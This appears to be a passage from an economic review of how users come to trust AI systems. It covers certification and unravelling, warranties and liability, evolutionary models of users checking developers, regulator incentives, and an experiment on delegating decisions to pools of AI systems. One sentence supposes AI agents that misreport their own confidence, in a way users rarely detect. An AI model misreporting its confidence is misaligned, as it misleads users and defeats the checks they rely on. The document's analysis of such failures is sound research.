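| 60% | 83% | 33% | Already too low |
| 80% | 94% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 97% | 89% | 67% |

Unverified systems are most likely to lose users whose standards the pool only just met before certification. In a pool that is 80% trustworthy, certifying a quarter of the good systems is enough to turn away users who need 75%, but users who need only 20% should keep using unverified systems until nearly all the good ones have certificates. A small developer without a certificate might therefore lose its business customers but keep its casual ones.

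In this simple model, certificates don't benefit users below the tipping value. Users still rely on every system, so the total stays at 20. They benefit only once they drop the unverified systems, and the trustworthy systems among those then lose users. If only 40 of the 100 systems were trustworthy, nobody would have relied on the pool without certificates, so certifying 10 of its systems would create a gain of 10 without taking users from the others.

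False passes reduce the benefit quickly. If 10 of the 40 untrustworthy systems also get certificates, the certified group contains 30 good systems and 10 bad ones. Relying on the certified group is worth 20, the same as users had before. The unverified group is now 50% trustworthy, so users have no reason to avoid it.

### When a missing certificate is bad news

Each new certificate makes the remaining systems look worse, which gives their developers more reason to get certified. With 30 certificates, 43% of the unverified systems are trustworthy, and with 45, 27% are. If proof is free and available to everyone, this continues until every trustworthy system has a certificate. Economists call this unravelling, and it also happens when quality has more than two grades.

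Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show why a seller who cannot lie will disclose what he knows. A box may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. He may say as little as he likes on the label. If the label says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the box has no label, she concludes that it is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number. The argument works even for a monopolist whom the buyer has never met and will never meet again.

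Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of evidence and can conceal but not falsify them. In a variant where the buyer can take in only some of the evidence, the salesman shows her the most favourable pieces, and she assumes that the others are no better than the worst piece he showed. Similarly, if a developer has run thirty tests and advertises five results, buyers who know about all thirty should assume that the other twenty-five came out no better than the weakest of the five.

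Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive, as Grossman acknowledges. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples, and a label costs as much as ten apples. Only sellers with more than twenty apples use labels, so unlabelled boxes hold ten apples on average and sell for that value. A seller with fifteen apples would keep the value of only five after paying for a label, so he sells his box without one. Buyers should expect fewer apples in an unlabelled box, but they shouldn't assume it is empty.

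It also stops if some sellers have nothing to show. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back, and leaves open the case where she cannot tell how much evidence the salesman has. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examines the related puzzle of why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. The explanation now associated with his article is that investors cannot be sure a manager has a forecast, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

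For AI systems, the equivalent is a good system that cannot get a certificate. Its developer may be unable to afford the test, or there may be no test for what the system does. Suppose again that 60 of 100 systems are trustworthy, and that every trustworthy system that can get a certificate does so. The share of trustworthy systems among those without one then depends on how many could have got it:

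- If 10% of the trustworthy systems could get one, 54 of the remaining 94 are trustworthy, or 57%.
- If half could, the share is 43%.
- If 90% could, it is 13%.
- If all could, it is zero.

A missing certificate is therefore evidence against a system only to the extent that good systems could have got one. If half of them could have, not having one halves the odds that a system is trustworthy. Access to certificates may also differ between developers. If 90% of good systems from large companies can get certificates but only 10% of those from small developers can, a large company's uncertified system is 13% likely to be trustworthy and a small developer's is 57% likely. A user who needs at least a 50% chance that a system is trustworthy should avoid the first and could still use the second, though real users may not interpret a missing certificate so carefully.

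If certificates become cheaper and easier to get, more good systems can be certified as trustworthy, but those that still can't be will look worse than they did before. If users know that a certification scheme covers coding assistants well but translation agents badly, the lack of a certificate shouldn't make them suspicious of a translation agent.

Some people would go further and require every developer to disclose what it knows. Grossman thinks this is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing, since buyers can ask and draw conclusions from silence. He also worries that a broad legal duty leads sellers who fear being sued to disclose so much irrelevant information that buyers struggle to find what matters. But he notes that such laws seem useful where a product, such as a house, could have so many defects that the buyer has no idea what to ask. An AI agent with access to someone's email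 is arguably a harder case. He advises extreme caution in applying his conclusion where disclosure is costly.

### Certifiers who gain by revealing little

Users need certifiers partly because outsiders can't learn some facts about a product however long they use it. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes" and include among their examples how extensively a developer tested its system. An assessor with inside access can learn these facts but has its own interests, and the conflict is clearest when developers certify themselves. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, cites the economist Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 result that a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality meets a minimal standard.

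The apple example shows why a certifier might prefer to reveal so little. Suppose a monopoly certifier sells the same stamp to any seller who pays, and buyers assume that a box without a stamp is empty. If every seller pays, a stamped box holds 50 apples on average and sells for 50, so the certifier can charge each seller almost 50. If it publishes exact numbers instead, it can earn at most 12.5 per seller on average, by charging 25 to sellers whose boxes are more than half full. The others would rather sell without a label. The meaningless stamp earns almost four times as much because sellers pay to avoid suspicion. If some products did more harm than good, the certifier would have reason to refuse to stamp those, which is how the minimal standard arises.

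A minimal standard may be enough for a user who could lose 10, but it gives little information to someone who could lose 990. Competition between certifiers might help. The seller with 100 apples keeps almost nothing after paying for the stamp, so it would pay a rival certifier 60 to publish the true number of apples. Once the best sellers switch, the average stamped box gets worse, so other sellers with good boxes have a reason to switch too.

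Another reply is to make the certifier's work easy to check. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes that a certifier publish a signed record of a public test that anyone can rerun, so that it acts more as a notary than a judge. The certifier could also post a bond that it forfeits if a repeat test shows it inflated a score, and users could compare its past ratings with their own results. The paper concedes that these measures would catch invented results but not a biased choice of tests. They also fail where nobody can repeat the test, and a certifier that colludes with a developer could still profit until users notice.

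An honest certificate can also measure the wrong thing. Cihon and colleagues distinguish this problem from inaccuracy, and they noted in 2021 that methods for testing the safety of AI systems were still under development. They are more optimistic about certification in general. They cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. The certificate may not have caused either difference, since well-run companies may be more likely to apply. It would still be good enough for a buyer choosing a supplier, because she only wants to know which companies are better.

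### Certificates that few users understand

Even an accurate certificate has little value to a developer whose customers don't know what it means. This is the main obstacle behind the quality trap in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The paper distinguishes its model from unravelling because a developer who stays silent loses nothing with users who could not have interpreted a certificate.

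Whether any company sells the better product can depend on how many users understand the certificate. Suppose a certificate costs a company 1 million, and the company earns 10 more from each customer who understands the certificate, after paying for the extra safety. It needs 100,000 such customers to cover the cost. If it has 500,000 customers, it will buy the certificate only if at least a fifth of them understand it. If only a tenth do, the company won't buy it, and even the customers who would have understood it can't get the safer product.

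The preprint proposes standardised certification, which increases the number of users who can reward quality. A single label used on many products is easier to learn than ten company-specific reports. An employer choosing an assistant for 5,000 staff, or a website that ranks agents, can also read the full certificate on behalf of many people. However, a simple label omits detail that a user with a lot at stake may need.

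### Signals that AI makes cheap to copy

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models people who use AI to produce evidence of their ability, such as a job applicant writing a cover letter. The reader sees the letter but not how the applicant wrote it. In the model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, which narrows the difference in effort that Spence's condition requires. Vaccari cites two 2025 studies, by Galdin and Silbert and by Cui and colleagues, which found that written applications had become less informative. Cui and colleagues also found that employers were shifting towards applicants' work histories.

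The signal may still work but cost more to send. In Spence's example, a unit of education costs the weaker group 1 and the stronger group 0.5, so the stronger group has to spend just over 0.5 to stand apart. Suppose the signal is a written application instead, and AI lowers the two costs to 0.6 and 0.4. A weaker applicant who would gain 1 by imitation can now produce up to 1.67 units before the cost exceeds the gain. The stronger applicant has to produce slightly more than that, which costs her about 0.67, so she spends more in total even though each unit costs her less. Vaccari similarly finds that AI assistance can make people worse off overall even when the signals still reveal everyone's ability.

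His model is about people, but something similar could happen with AI developers. A long, careful safety report used to take skilled staff weeks, so writing one was some evidence that a company employed such staff. If a language model can draft a convincing report in an afternoon, a careless company can publish one too, and readers will learn little from it beyond what they can check.

The alternative in Vaccari's model is hard evidence, such as a supervised work trial, which AI cannot easily produce for the applicant. If employers can demand enough of it, this evidence alone separates stronger applicants from weaker ones. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a test run by an outsider, though this works only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. Demanding more hard evidence does not always leave employers better informed, because the company selling AI assistance may then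 find it more profitable to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and its new offer can help the weaker applicants pass as stronger ones.

### Warranties, bonds and liability

An unsafe developer cannot use AI to imitate a promise to pay for failures, because the developer still has to pay. Grossman considers warranties for cases where a seller cannot prove quality directly but everyone can see whether the product breaks down. A full warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the product breaks down, so she doesn't need to know its quality. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, she should suspect that he expects breakdowns. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more. He noted that he could buy insurance against theft, but not from the company that sold him a burglar alarm.

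Suppose the developer of a bicycle-selling agent promises to pay 40 if the agent gives the bicycle away. A safe agent does this in one of every hundred sales and an unsafe one does it half the time, so the promise costs their developers an average of 0.4 and 20 per sale, respectively. If appearing safe brings in an extra 15 per sale, only the safe agent's developer makes the promise. But the promise deters developers of unsafe agents much less if users often cannot notice the failure and prove it.

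| Failures that users can prove | Cost to the unsafe developer of promising 40 | Promise needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 30 |
| Half | 10 | 60 |
| One in ten | 2 | 300 |
| One in a hundred | 0.2 | 3,000 |

A user promised 300 for a bicycle worth 40 could profit by staging a failure. Grossman's argument assumes that buyers cannot affect whether the product breaks down. With a bond, the developer deposits money in advance and forfeits it after a proven failure. This avoids some of the problem because only part of the money needs to go to the user. The deposit also shows that the developer has the money. But it ties up money that a small developer may not have, and somebody has to judge whether a failure occurred.

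*Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers expect prices above their costs, and this future income works much like a bond. A new developer has no such income to lose, so it would benefit most from posting a bond, but it is also the least able to afford one.

Insurance could let a small developer make large promises. Bauer, who works at a compliance firm, examines this idea in a working paper about professional firms that use AI. A firm promises to compensate clients for AI errors that its staff fail to catch, and the promise is worth only as much as clients can collect. In his model, insurance does not widen the range of stakes over which one such promise can separate good firms from bad, unless the insurer also inspects the firms. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium without inspecting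 them, the insured part of the promise costs good and bad firms the same, so it fails Spence's condition.

Suppose a firm sets aside 1 million to back its promise and its insurer adds 10 million. If the insurer never inspects the firm, the range of stakes over which the promise can tell firms apart is just as wide as with the 1 million alone. If inspections reveal the firm's true quality half the time and premiums are fair, the range is as wide as if the firm had set aside 6 million itself. Bauer reports that insurers began selling dedicated AI liability cover with limits in the tens of millions in 2025 and 2026. But in January 2026, general liability policies also began to exclude generative AI. By his argument, the new cover will help clients tell firms apart only to the extent that insurers inspect what the firms do.

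Legal liability is less useful as a signal, because the law imposes it on every supplier and none can stand out by accepting it. But it can raise the cost of supplying unsafe systems. In the opening example, an unsafe system costs 10 to supply and does 50 of damage to its user. If users could recover all of that, the unsafe supplier's cost would rise to 60, the same as the safe supplier's. If they recovered only a fifth, unsafe supply would still be 40 cheaper. In *AI as a Credence Good*, liability can shrink the range of conditions in which every firm sells low quality, even if users cannot read a certificate, and it never widens that range. But a user who never discovers that her agent sold the bicycle too cheaply will not sue or claim on a warranty or bond.

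## Models in which users check and developers adapt

In the bicycle seller's calculation, her own checking never changed how many agents were trustworthy. But developers notice how closely their users check. If most users review what an agent did for them, a careless developer loses customers and has a reason to take more care. If hardly anyone checks, taking care only adds to the developer's expenses. The share of trustworthy agents and the amount of monitoring (the checking users do themselves, which takes effort) therefore depend on each other.

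### Why cheats come back

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a selfish person would be better off with a conscience. For example, a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a known blusher has a great advantage in situations that require trust. Honest people can therefore do better than cheats if others can tell who is honest. Judging character takes effort, and according to *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' summary of the argument, a society has more cheats when it takes more effort.

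When few developers cheat, the effort of checking outweighs the losses it prevents, so users stop checking and cheating succeeds. As cheating spreads, checking becomes worthwhile again, and cheats find fewer users to exploit. The population ends up with a mix of honest and cheating developers.

Suppose a check costs the bicycle seller 2 and always reveals whether an agent is trustworthy. A good agent earns her 10 and a bad one loses her 40, so a check is worth buying only if more than 2/40, or 5%, of agents are bad. If 1% are bad, she and users like her won't check, and bad agents will spread until they reach about 5%. At 5%, users who don't check lose an average of 2 to bad agents, the same as the cost of a check.

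Developers' payoffs determine what share of users check in equilibrium. Suppose a safe developer earns 15 from every user, while an unsafe one earns 20 from each user who doesn't check and is turned away by those who do. The two developers earn the same when a quarter of users check, and the unsafe one earns more when fewer do.

A small fine can therefore fail to make developers safer. If a regulator fines unsafe developers 3 per user, they earn 17 from each user who doesn't check, and only 12% of users need to check to deter them. Users respond by checking less, so the unsafe share stays at 5%. Only a fine above 5, the amount developers save by cutting corners, makes safety more profitable when nobody checks.

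Larger losses do reduce the unsafe share. If a bad agent could cost the seller 400, she would check whenever more than 0.5% of agents were bad. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), which models impostors and the people they try to fool, gives conditions under which higher stakes lead to more effort to detect impostors and fewer attempts to pose as someone else.

### How cheap and reliable a check has to be

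*The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net* (Güth and Kliemt, 2004) examines when trustworthy people can survive among a huge number of strangers. One person decides whether to trust, and the other then rewards the trust or exploits it. Trustworthy people reward it because they want to, even when they would gain more by exploiting it. Everyone chooses rationally given what they want, but the kind of person who does better materially becomes more common. Similarly, engineers who care only about quality may run a company that grows because customers happen to pay for quality.

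If nobody can recognise trustworthiness, it dies out. Exploiters earn more as long as people trust, so the trustworthy share falls until trusting is no longer worthwhile. After that, people trust only by mistake, but each mistake still benefits exploiters, so the remaining trustworthy people slowly disappear. If recognition is free and perfect, only trustworthy people survive.

The interesting cases lie between these extremes. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, derive the range of trustworthy shares in which a perfect but costly check is worth having. With B and L as the user's gain and loss, as before, and k as the cost of a check, it is

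k/B < s < 1 − k/L.

Checking isn't worthwhile outside this range, because there are too few good systems to find below it and too few bad ones to avoid above it. The range narrows around the break-even share as checks become more expensive, and disappears when k reaches BL/(B + L), which is 8 for the bicycle seller.

In Güth and Kliemt's analysis, a population that starts above the lower limit moves to the upper limit and stays there, while one that starts below it loses all its trustworthy members. The result below applies this analysis to a pool in which users gain 10 from a good agent and lose 40 from a bad one.

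| Cost of a check | Trustworthy share needed at the start | Share at which the pool settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% |
| 6 | 60% | 85% |
| More than 8 | No share is enough | 0% |

Errors in the check also narrow the range in which it is worth using. The check in the earlier examples passes 95% of trustworthy systems and 20% of untrustworthy ones. At a cost of 2, it is worth using when between 57% and 92% of systems are trustworthy, compared with 20% and 95% for a perfect check. The errors therefore barely lower the share of trustworthy systems that a good pool can reach, but they make it much harder for a pool with few trustworthy systems to recover.

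Güth and Kliemt applied this model to the auction site eBay. They thought its founders had been lucky to start with enough honest traders, and that users had become so confident that they no longer checked. They therefore expected honesty to decline and fraud to rise. They based this prediction on the model and offered no measurements to support it.

The outcome also depends on how people come to check. In the 2004 analysis, people decide whether a check is worthwhile, and the population settles. In Güth, Kliemt and Peleg's model, the ability to check instead spreads or dies out depending on how well the people who have it do. The shares of trustworthy people and of checkers then circle around the mixed state without reaching it. A fall in trustworthiness could therefore be part of a cycle, which would be hard to distinguish from a collapse while it was happening.

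### Five kinds of user and two kinds of developer

Many of these models use replicator dynamics, a rule under which strategies that do better than average become more common. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by how far its payoff exceeds the average. For example, if 10% of users check and earn 2 more than the average, their share grows at a rate of 0.2. If 30% avoid AI and earn 1 less than the average, their share shrinks at a rate of 0.3. Users don't need to calculate anything for this to happen, as long as they tend to copy those who are doing better.

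*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to model users and AI developers who deal with each other repeatedly. It defines trust as checking less often, so an observer can measure trust by counting checks. Developers supply either safe or unsafe AI, and users follow one of five strategies. The table gives each strategy's average payoff per round over ten rounds, using the paper's main values. Safe AI adds 4 to the user's payoff, unsafe AI subtracts 0.8, and in this case a check subtracts 0.5.

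| User strategy | What the user does | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Uses the AI and never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never adopt | Stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tries the AI, checks every round, and continues only while the developer is safe | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Trust after good conduct | Plays tit-for-tat until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
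| Give up after bad conduct | Plays tit-for-tat until it has seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then stays away and checks a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 |

The paper writes the payoff from unsafe AI as μ times the payoff from safe AI, so μ is −0.2 here. If a share α of developers is safe, always adopting beats never adopting when α + (1 − α)μ is above zero, which means that

α > −μ/(1 − μ).

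This equals the earlier break-even share, because μ is −L/B. If unsafe AI does four times as much harm as safe AI does good, as with the bicycle seller's possible loss of 40, μ is −4 and 80% of developers must be safe. For the mild harm in the paper, 17% is enough.

With the payoffs in the table, some form of checking does better than both always adopting and never adopting when between 8% and 49% of developers are safe. This range widens to between 3% and 93% if a check lowers the user's payoff by 0.1, and shrinks to between 16% and 20% if it lowers the payoff by 1. When checking lowers the payoff only slightly, it can therefore bring users back to a market with very few safe developers, where adopting without checking would still be a mistake.

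Developers earn 4 per round from each user, pay 0.5 for safety and pay a penalty if users adopt their unsafe AI. Bashir and colleagues find three simple states that can last:

- Nobody adopts AI, and developers supply only unsafe AI. This state is stable whenever unsafe AI harms users.
- Everyone adopts unsafe AI. This is stable only if unsafe AI is still better than nothing and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
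- Everyone adopts safe AI. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

The empty market can last no matter how high the penalty is, because a developer with no users has nothing to be punished for and would only lose money by making its AI safe. A tough new law would therefore not be enough to revive the market.

The cost of monitoring doesn't appear in the condition for the good state, and in that state nobody monitors. The penalty alone keeps developers safe, because unsafe developers in the model pay it whether or not any user checks. If a real regulator caught only one unsafe developer in five, the fine would have to be more than five times the cost of safety to have the same effect. Monitoring still matters because it influences which of the possible states the market ends up in. Bashir and colleagues therefore conclude that a good outcome needs both meaningful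 penalties and affordable checks.

Monitoring can also keep developers from acting unsafely for a while when the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. The paper's simulations with large populations set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5. When checks cost little, all developers soon become safe. When a check costs 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles, because users stop checking safe developers, who then become unsafe again. When a check costs 1, most users at first adopt without checking, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses.

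Bashir and colleagues associate the safe outcome in these simulations with the good state, but by their own condition that state is unstable when the penalty is 0.1. The safe outcome instead depends on users who check, because the payoffs make safety the better choice for developers as long as at least 11% of adopting users check. But each of those users would do slightly better by leaving the checking to others, so this protection could gradually disappear.

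### Regulators who need a reason to enforce

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds the regulators who impose penalties as a third population with interests of their own. In its basic model, enforcing the rules costs regulators money and brings them nothing in return, so no regulator enforces them. All developers then supply unsafe AI, and raising the fine makes no difference.

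One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. But once developers behave safely, regulators have no one to catch and earn no reward, so they stop enforcing and unsafe AI returns. In the simulations, rewards produce some safe development and some enforcement if unsafe AI is still useful to users, but users don't adopt AI at all if unsafe AI harms them.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record. In this version, a regulator earns 4 in funding when a user adopts, and enforcement costs 0.5. Regulators therefore gain from continuing to enforce even when every developer is already safe, as long as more than one in eight of all users (0.5/4) adopt on this condition. With a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, developers gain from complying if more than a third of their encounters involve both a user who would adopt and a regulator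 who enforces.

With these low costs, conditional trust leads to safe AI whether unsafe AI is harmful or just less useful. It fails when enforcement costs 5, because no regulator can recover that from funding of 4. If unsafe AI harms users, developers then never make AI safe and users never adopt it. If unsafe AI would still have benefited users somewhat, conditional trust makes things worse by stopping them from using it. Alalawi and colleagues therefore suggest that governments invest in their own capacity to assess AI systems and subsidise promising evaluators.

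The remedy depends on users knowing a regulator's record without having to pay for the knowledge. The model also leaves out people who adopt AI whatever the record is. If looking up the record took some effort, such people would do slightly better than careful users for as long as regulators did their job, and more users would copy them. Enforcement would survive only while one user in eight still looked. (Researchers have also had language models play games like this one, in experiments that Bashir and colleagues cite.)

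### When not checking spreads

Users can stop checking AI answers even when developers give them no reason to stop. In Biswas's simulations, this happens when users see others accept answers unchecked. The share of people who verify answers falls from 29% to 0.2% as this social influence rises from zero to its strongest setting. Experience doesn't correct them well, because they learn how good an answer was only by verifying it, and unchecked use leaves them with a vaguer and more flattering impression.

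A simplified version of the model shows how this could produce a sudden collapse. Let u be the share of people who don't check, c the advantage of being careful, w the strength of the social pull and θ how sharply people respond to differences in payoff. A stable share has to satisfy

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(wu − c))).

If θ is 10, w is 0.6 and c is 0.3, the share of people who don't check can settle at either 7% or 93% in the same population. A temporary fashion for unchecked use could move the share from 7% to 93%, and it would stay there after the fashion passed. Two such outcomes are possible only if θw is above 4 and c falls within a certain range.

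The sudden jump disappears in the full simulation, where people differ in skill and trust and tasks vary in difficulty. Checking instead declines smoothly, and populations reach the same outcome whether they start with high or low trust. Biswas therefore expects overreliance to build gradually in practice, which would make it harder to notice.

The simulations also compare remedies for a population in which a weak AI handles hard tasks and people can see others using it without checking it. Regret in the table is the average value people lose by not making the best available choice.

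| Remedy | People who verify | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Cheaper checking | 12% | 0.24 |
| Weaker social pull | 17% | 0.20 |
| Making verification visible | 100% | 0.07 |

Making checking easier is the least effective remedy in Biswas's model, although it is central in Bashir and colleagues' model. This is partly because better monitoring makes developers improve their AI in Bashir and colleagues' model, whereas the AI never improves in Biswas's. The comparison between remedies is also uneven, because the influence of seeing others check was set at more than three times the influence of seeing others not check. Weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. When Biswas varied the model's settings for this population, the difficulty of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor. The ranking of remedies is therefore much less certain than the decline in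 checking.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that delegating to AI can make sense for each person but lower the standards of knowledge that everyone shares. Communication and institutional norms could prevent this by committing people to check. For instance, a newspaper that requires its reporters to verify AI answers removes the temptation to leave the checking to others.

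Biswas's model has no developers who respond, and users in Bashir and colleagues' model copy the most successful behavior rather than the most common. Combining responsive developers with users who copy the majority could be worse than either model. If such copying pushed checking below the level that keeps developers building safe AI, the AI would deteriorate just as users had stopped checking it.

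### What changes with the assumptions

Bashir and colleagues test the assumption that agents copy one another by simulating 100 users and 100 developers who each learn from their own results instead. The agents use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Expensive checks still lead to unsafe AI and no adoption, but with the standard settings this happens at a cost of about 2 rather than 1. If agents learn faster and experiment less, it happens at a cost of 1 again. If they try random strategies 10% of the time, 56% of developers build safe AI even at a cost of 2. Some of those random choices are checking strategies, so checking never disappears completely.

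The claim that expensive checks undermine safety therefore still holds after the change, but the cost at which they do so varies by at least a factor of two. Whether the market settles or cycles also depends on how people learn. The coexistence of honest and dishonest types depends less on such assumptions. In Adriani and Sonderegger's (2013) model, trustworthy people expect others to resemble them, so they are less afraid to trade. This can make up for what they lose by being honest, and a stable mix of trustworthy and opportunistic people is possible there too.

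Most of these models are also "well-mixed", meaning that anyone is equally likely to deal with or copy anyone else. Biswas compared random networks with networks in which a few people have many connections, and found almost no difference as long as people learned from each other's experiences. Well-connected people made a difference when they passed on opinions instead. If they distrusted AI, overreliance fell from about 0.30 to 0.27.

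These papers report no similar test for developers, for whom the assumption looks weaker. Güth and Kliemt assume so many participants that no single one affects the general level of trust. If five companies of equal size served the whole market, one company's decision to cut corners would immediately lower the safe share of the market by 20 percentage points. A company that large might also decide against cutting corners because it knew that its own failure would drive users away from AI in general.

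In Bashir and colleagues' model, checks never miss unsafe behaviour. That is a generous assumption for services whose failures users may never notice, or for AI agents that misreport their own confidence. If each check reveals unsafe behaviour only some of the time, and users leave once they see it, more users must check to keep developers behaving safely. With the paper's payoffs and a penalty of 0.1, the share of adopting users who must check every round rises quickly as checks become less reliable.

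| Chance that a check reveals unsafe behaviour | Users who must check |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 2% | Even 100% is not enough |

At the bottom of the table, an unsafe developer keeps a careful customer for nine of the ten rounds on average. Only better checks or a larger penalty would solve this, not more vigilance.

The payoffs are also invented, and the results depend heavily on them. In Bashir and colleagues' main example, the harm to a user from unsafe AI is only a fifth of the benefit from safe AI, so users soon stop checking when each check lowers their payoff by 1. If the harm were four times the benefit, the same checks would be worthwhile whenever between 41% and 97% of developers were safe, and users would keep checking until very few unsafe developers were left. But users would also stay away from any market in which fewer than 41% of developers were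 safe, compared with 16% when the harm is mild, which would make a mostly unsafe market harder to restart.

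## Experiments in which people choose from a mixed pool of AI systems

The models above assume that users respond to the trustworthy share of a pool, either by calculation or by copying people who do better. Erlei and colleagues tested how well people do this. They recruited 330 people online, and each person made thirty decisions with a pool of ten AI systems to turn to. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group.

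The decisions came in three blocks of ten. Participants judged whether a photographed skin lesion was benign or malignant, whether to accept a loan application, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, a participant either answered herself or picked a system to answer for her. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, and a wrong one earned nothing. She then learned whether the answer was right, and ten new systems with the same mix of good and bad replaced the old ones, so she couldn't find a good system and stay with it.

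Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others could also see an accuracy score by moving the mouse over a system. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones scored about 90%, and the other bad ones scored about 65%. A high score is therefore a check that every good system passes, with a false-pass rate of 33%. These six groups had 50 people each. The remaining 30 people chose from the pool with nine bad systems and also saw a rating of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

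### Where the break-even share lies

Good systems were right 90% of the time and earned 27 coins per decision on average, while bad ones were right 15% of the time and earned 4.5. Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that participants would be right 55% of the time on their own, which earns 16.5. Using a good system therefore earns the user 10.5 coins more than deciding alone, and using a bad one earns 12 fewer, so the user breaks even when 12/22.5, or 53%, of the systems are good. This break-even share falls to 28% if the user picks only systems with high scores.

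The table gives the average gain or loss from delegating a decision instead of making it alone.

| Good systems in the pool | Delegating without scores | Good systems among the high scorers | Delegating to a high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | +3.75 | 7 of 8 | +7.7 |
| 4 of 10 | −3 | 4 of 6 | +3 |
| 1 of 10 | −9.75 | 1 of 4 | −6.4 |

(The paper prints somewhat different values for the best and worst pools. Its values for the worst pool would be correct if participants working alone were right 50% of the time.) An average participant who wanted to earn as much as possible would always delegate in the best pool and never in the worst. The scores change what she should do only in the middle pool.

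The paper is inconsistent about whether participants knew how many systems were bad. It assumes in its model that people who saw scores also knew the number, but it reports that nobody told them in the experiment. They probably weren't told, since the researchers kept asking participants to estimate the number. A careful participant who saw scores could still have worked it out. Two thirds of the bad systems had low scores, so the number of bad systems was always one and a half times the number of low scores.

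One passage also says that bad systems are wrong 15% of the time, which would make them almost as useful as the good ones, but the earnings rule this out. In the worst pool without scores, delegating everything cost a participant about 93 coins per ten decisions compared with delegating nothing, close to the 97.5 expected if bad systems are right 15% of the time.

A system that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question does much worse than random guessing. If the bad systems had guessed at random, each would have cost the user only 1.5 coins, and the break-even share would have been 12.5%. The experiment is therefore about systems that mislead their users, whereas many poor real products are only useless.

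### Reliance fell gradually

Participants delegated 60% of their decisions when seven of the ten systems were good, 48% when four were, and 33% when one was. These figures combine the groups with and without scores. Delegation did not drop suddenly around the break-even share.

We should expect some of this smoothness even if everyone chooses sensibly, because people differ in skill. Without scores, someone who is right 40% of the time alone breaks even by delegating when 33% of the pool is good, while someone who is right 70% of the time breaks even at 73%. The first person should delegate in the middle pool, and the second should not delegate even in the best pool. Participants took their own ability into account to some extent. On hotel reviews and loans, those who did better alone than the pool would have generally delegated less.

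Low skill can't explain why people delegated a third of their decisions in the worst pool, because anyone could have done better by tossing a coin. A system picked at random there was right 22.5% of the time, and one picked from the high scorers was right 34% of the time. A few early delegations would have been a reasonable way to learn about the pool, but Erlei and colleagues report that delegation stayed fairly high throughout. People without scores would lose 9.75 coins per delegation, so delegating a third of their decisions would cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned alone.

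They had enough information to do better. Ten delegations to randomly chosen systems produce about seven correct answers in the best pool and about two in the worst. Getting seven right favours the best pool over the worst by about 160 to 1, though it favours the best pool over the middle one by only about 3.5 to 1, so those two are much harder to tell apart. But people without scores adjusted slowly. By the paper's estimates, someone who delegated half the time at the start would delegate about 67% of the time by the thirtieth decision in the best pool and 39% in the worst.

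People overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates barely improved. This pattern would fit people starting with a middling guess and adjusting it too little. Those who stopped delegating also stopped learning about the pool, because making a decision alone reveals nothing about the systems. That could keep someone too pessimistic about a good pool, but it doesn't explain why people kept using a bad one.

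Inaccurate beliefs are a plausible reason for the weak response, because people seem to act on what they believe about an AI system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought an AI system was more likely to be right were substantially more likely to delegate decisions to it. The link was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for questions about images, where people often delegated anyway. The study measured beliefs rather than assigning them, so other differences between participants could explain part of the link.

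When the share of good systems fell from 70% to 10%, use of the pool fell by a little under half. If users in real markets respond this weakly, the collapse described in the models would happen more slowly. Suppliers would also have less reason to care about quality, because a bad system in the worst pool still attracted customers and, without scores, attracted as many as the good one.

### Scores changed which systems people chose

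People who saw accuracy scores delegated about as often as people who didn't. The estimates are imprecise, especially for the best pool, where a moderate increase is possible. The one hint of such an increase is that, in the best pool, participants who saw scores delegated all ten decisions in 35% of ten-decision blocks, compared with 19% for those who didn't.

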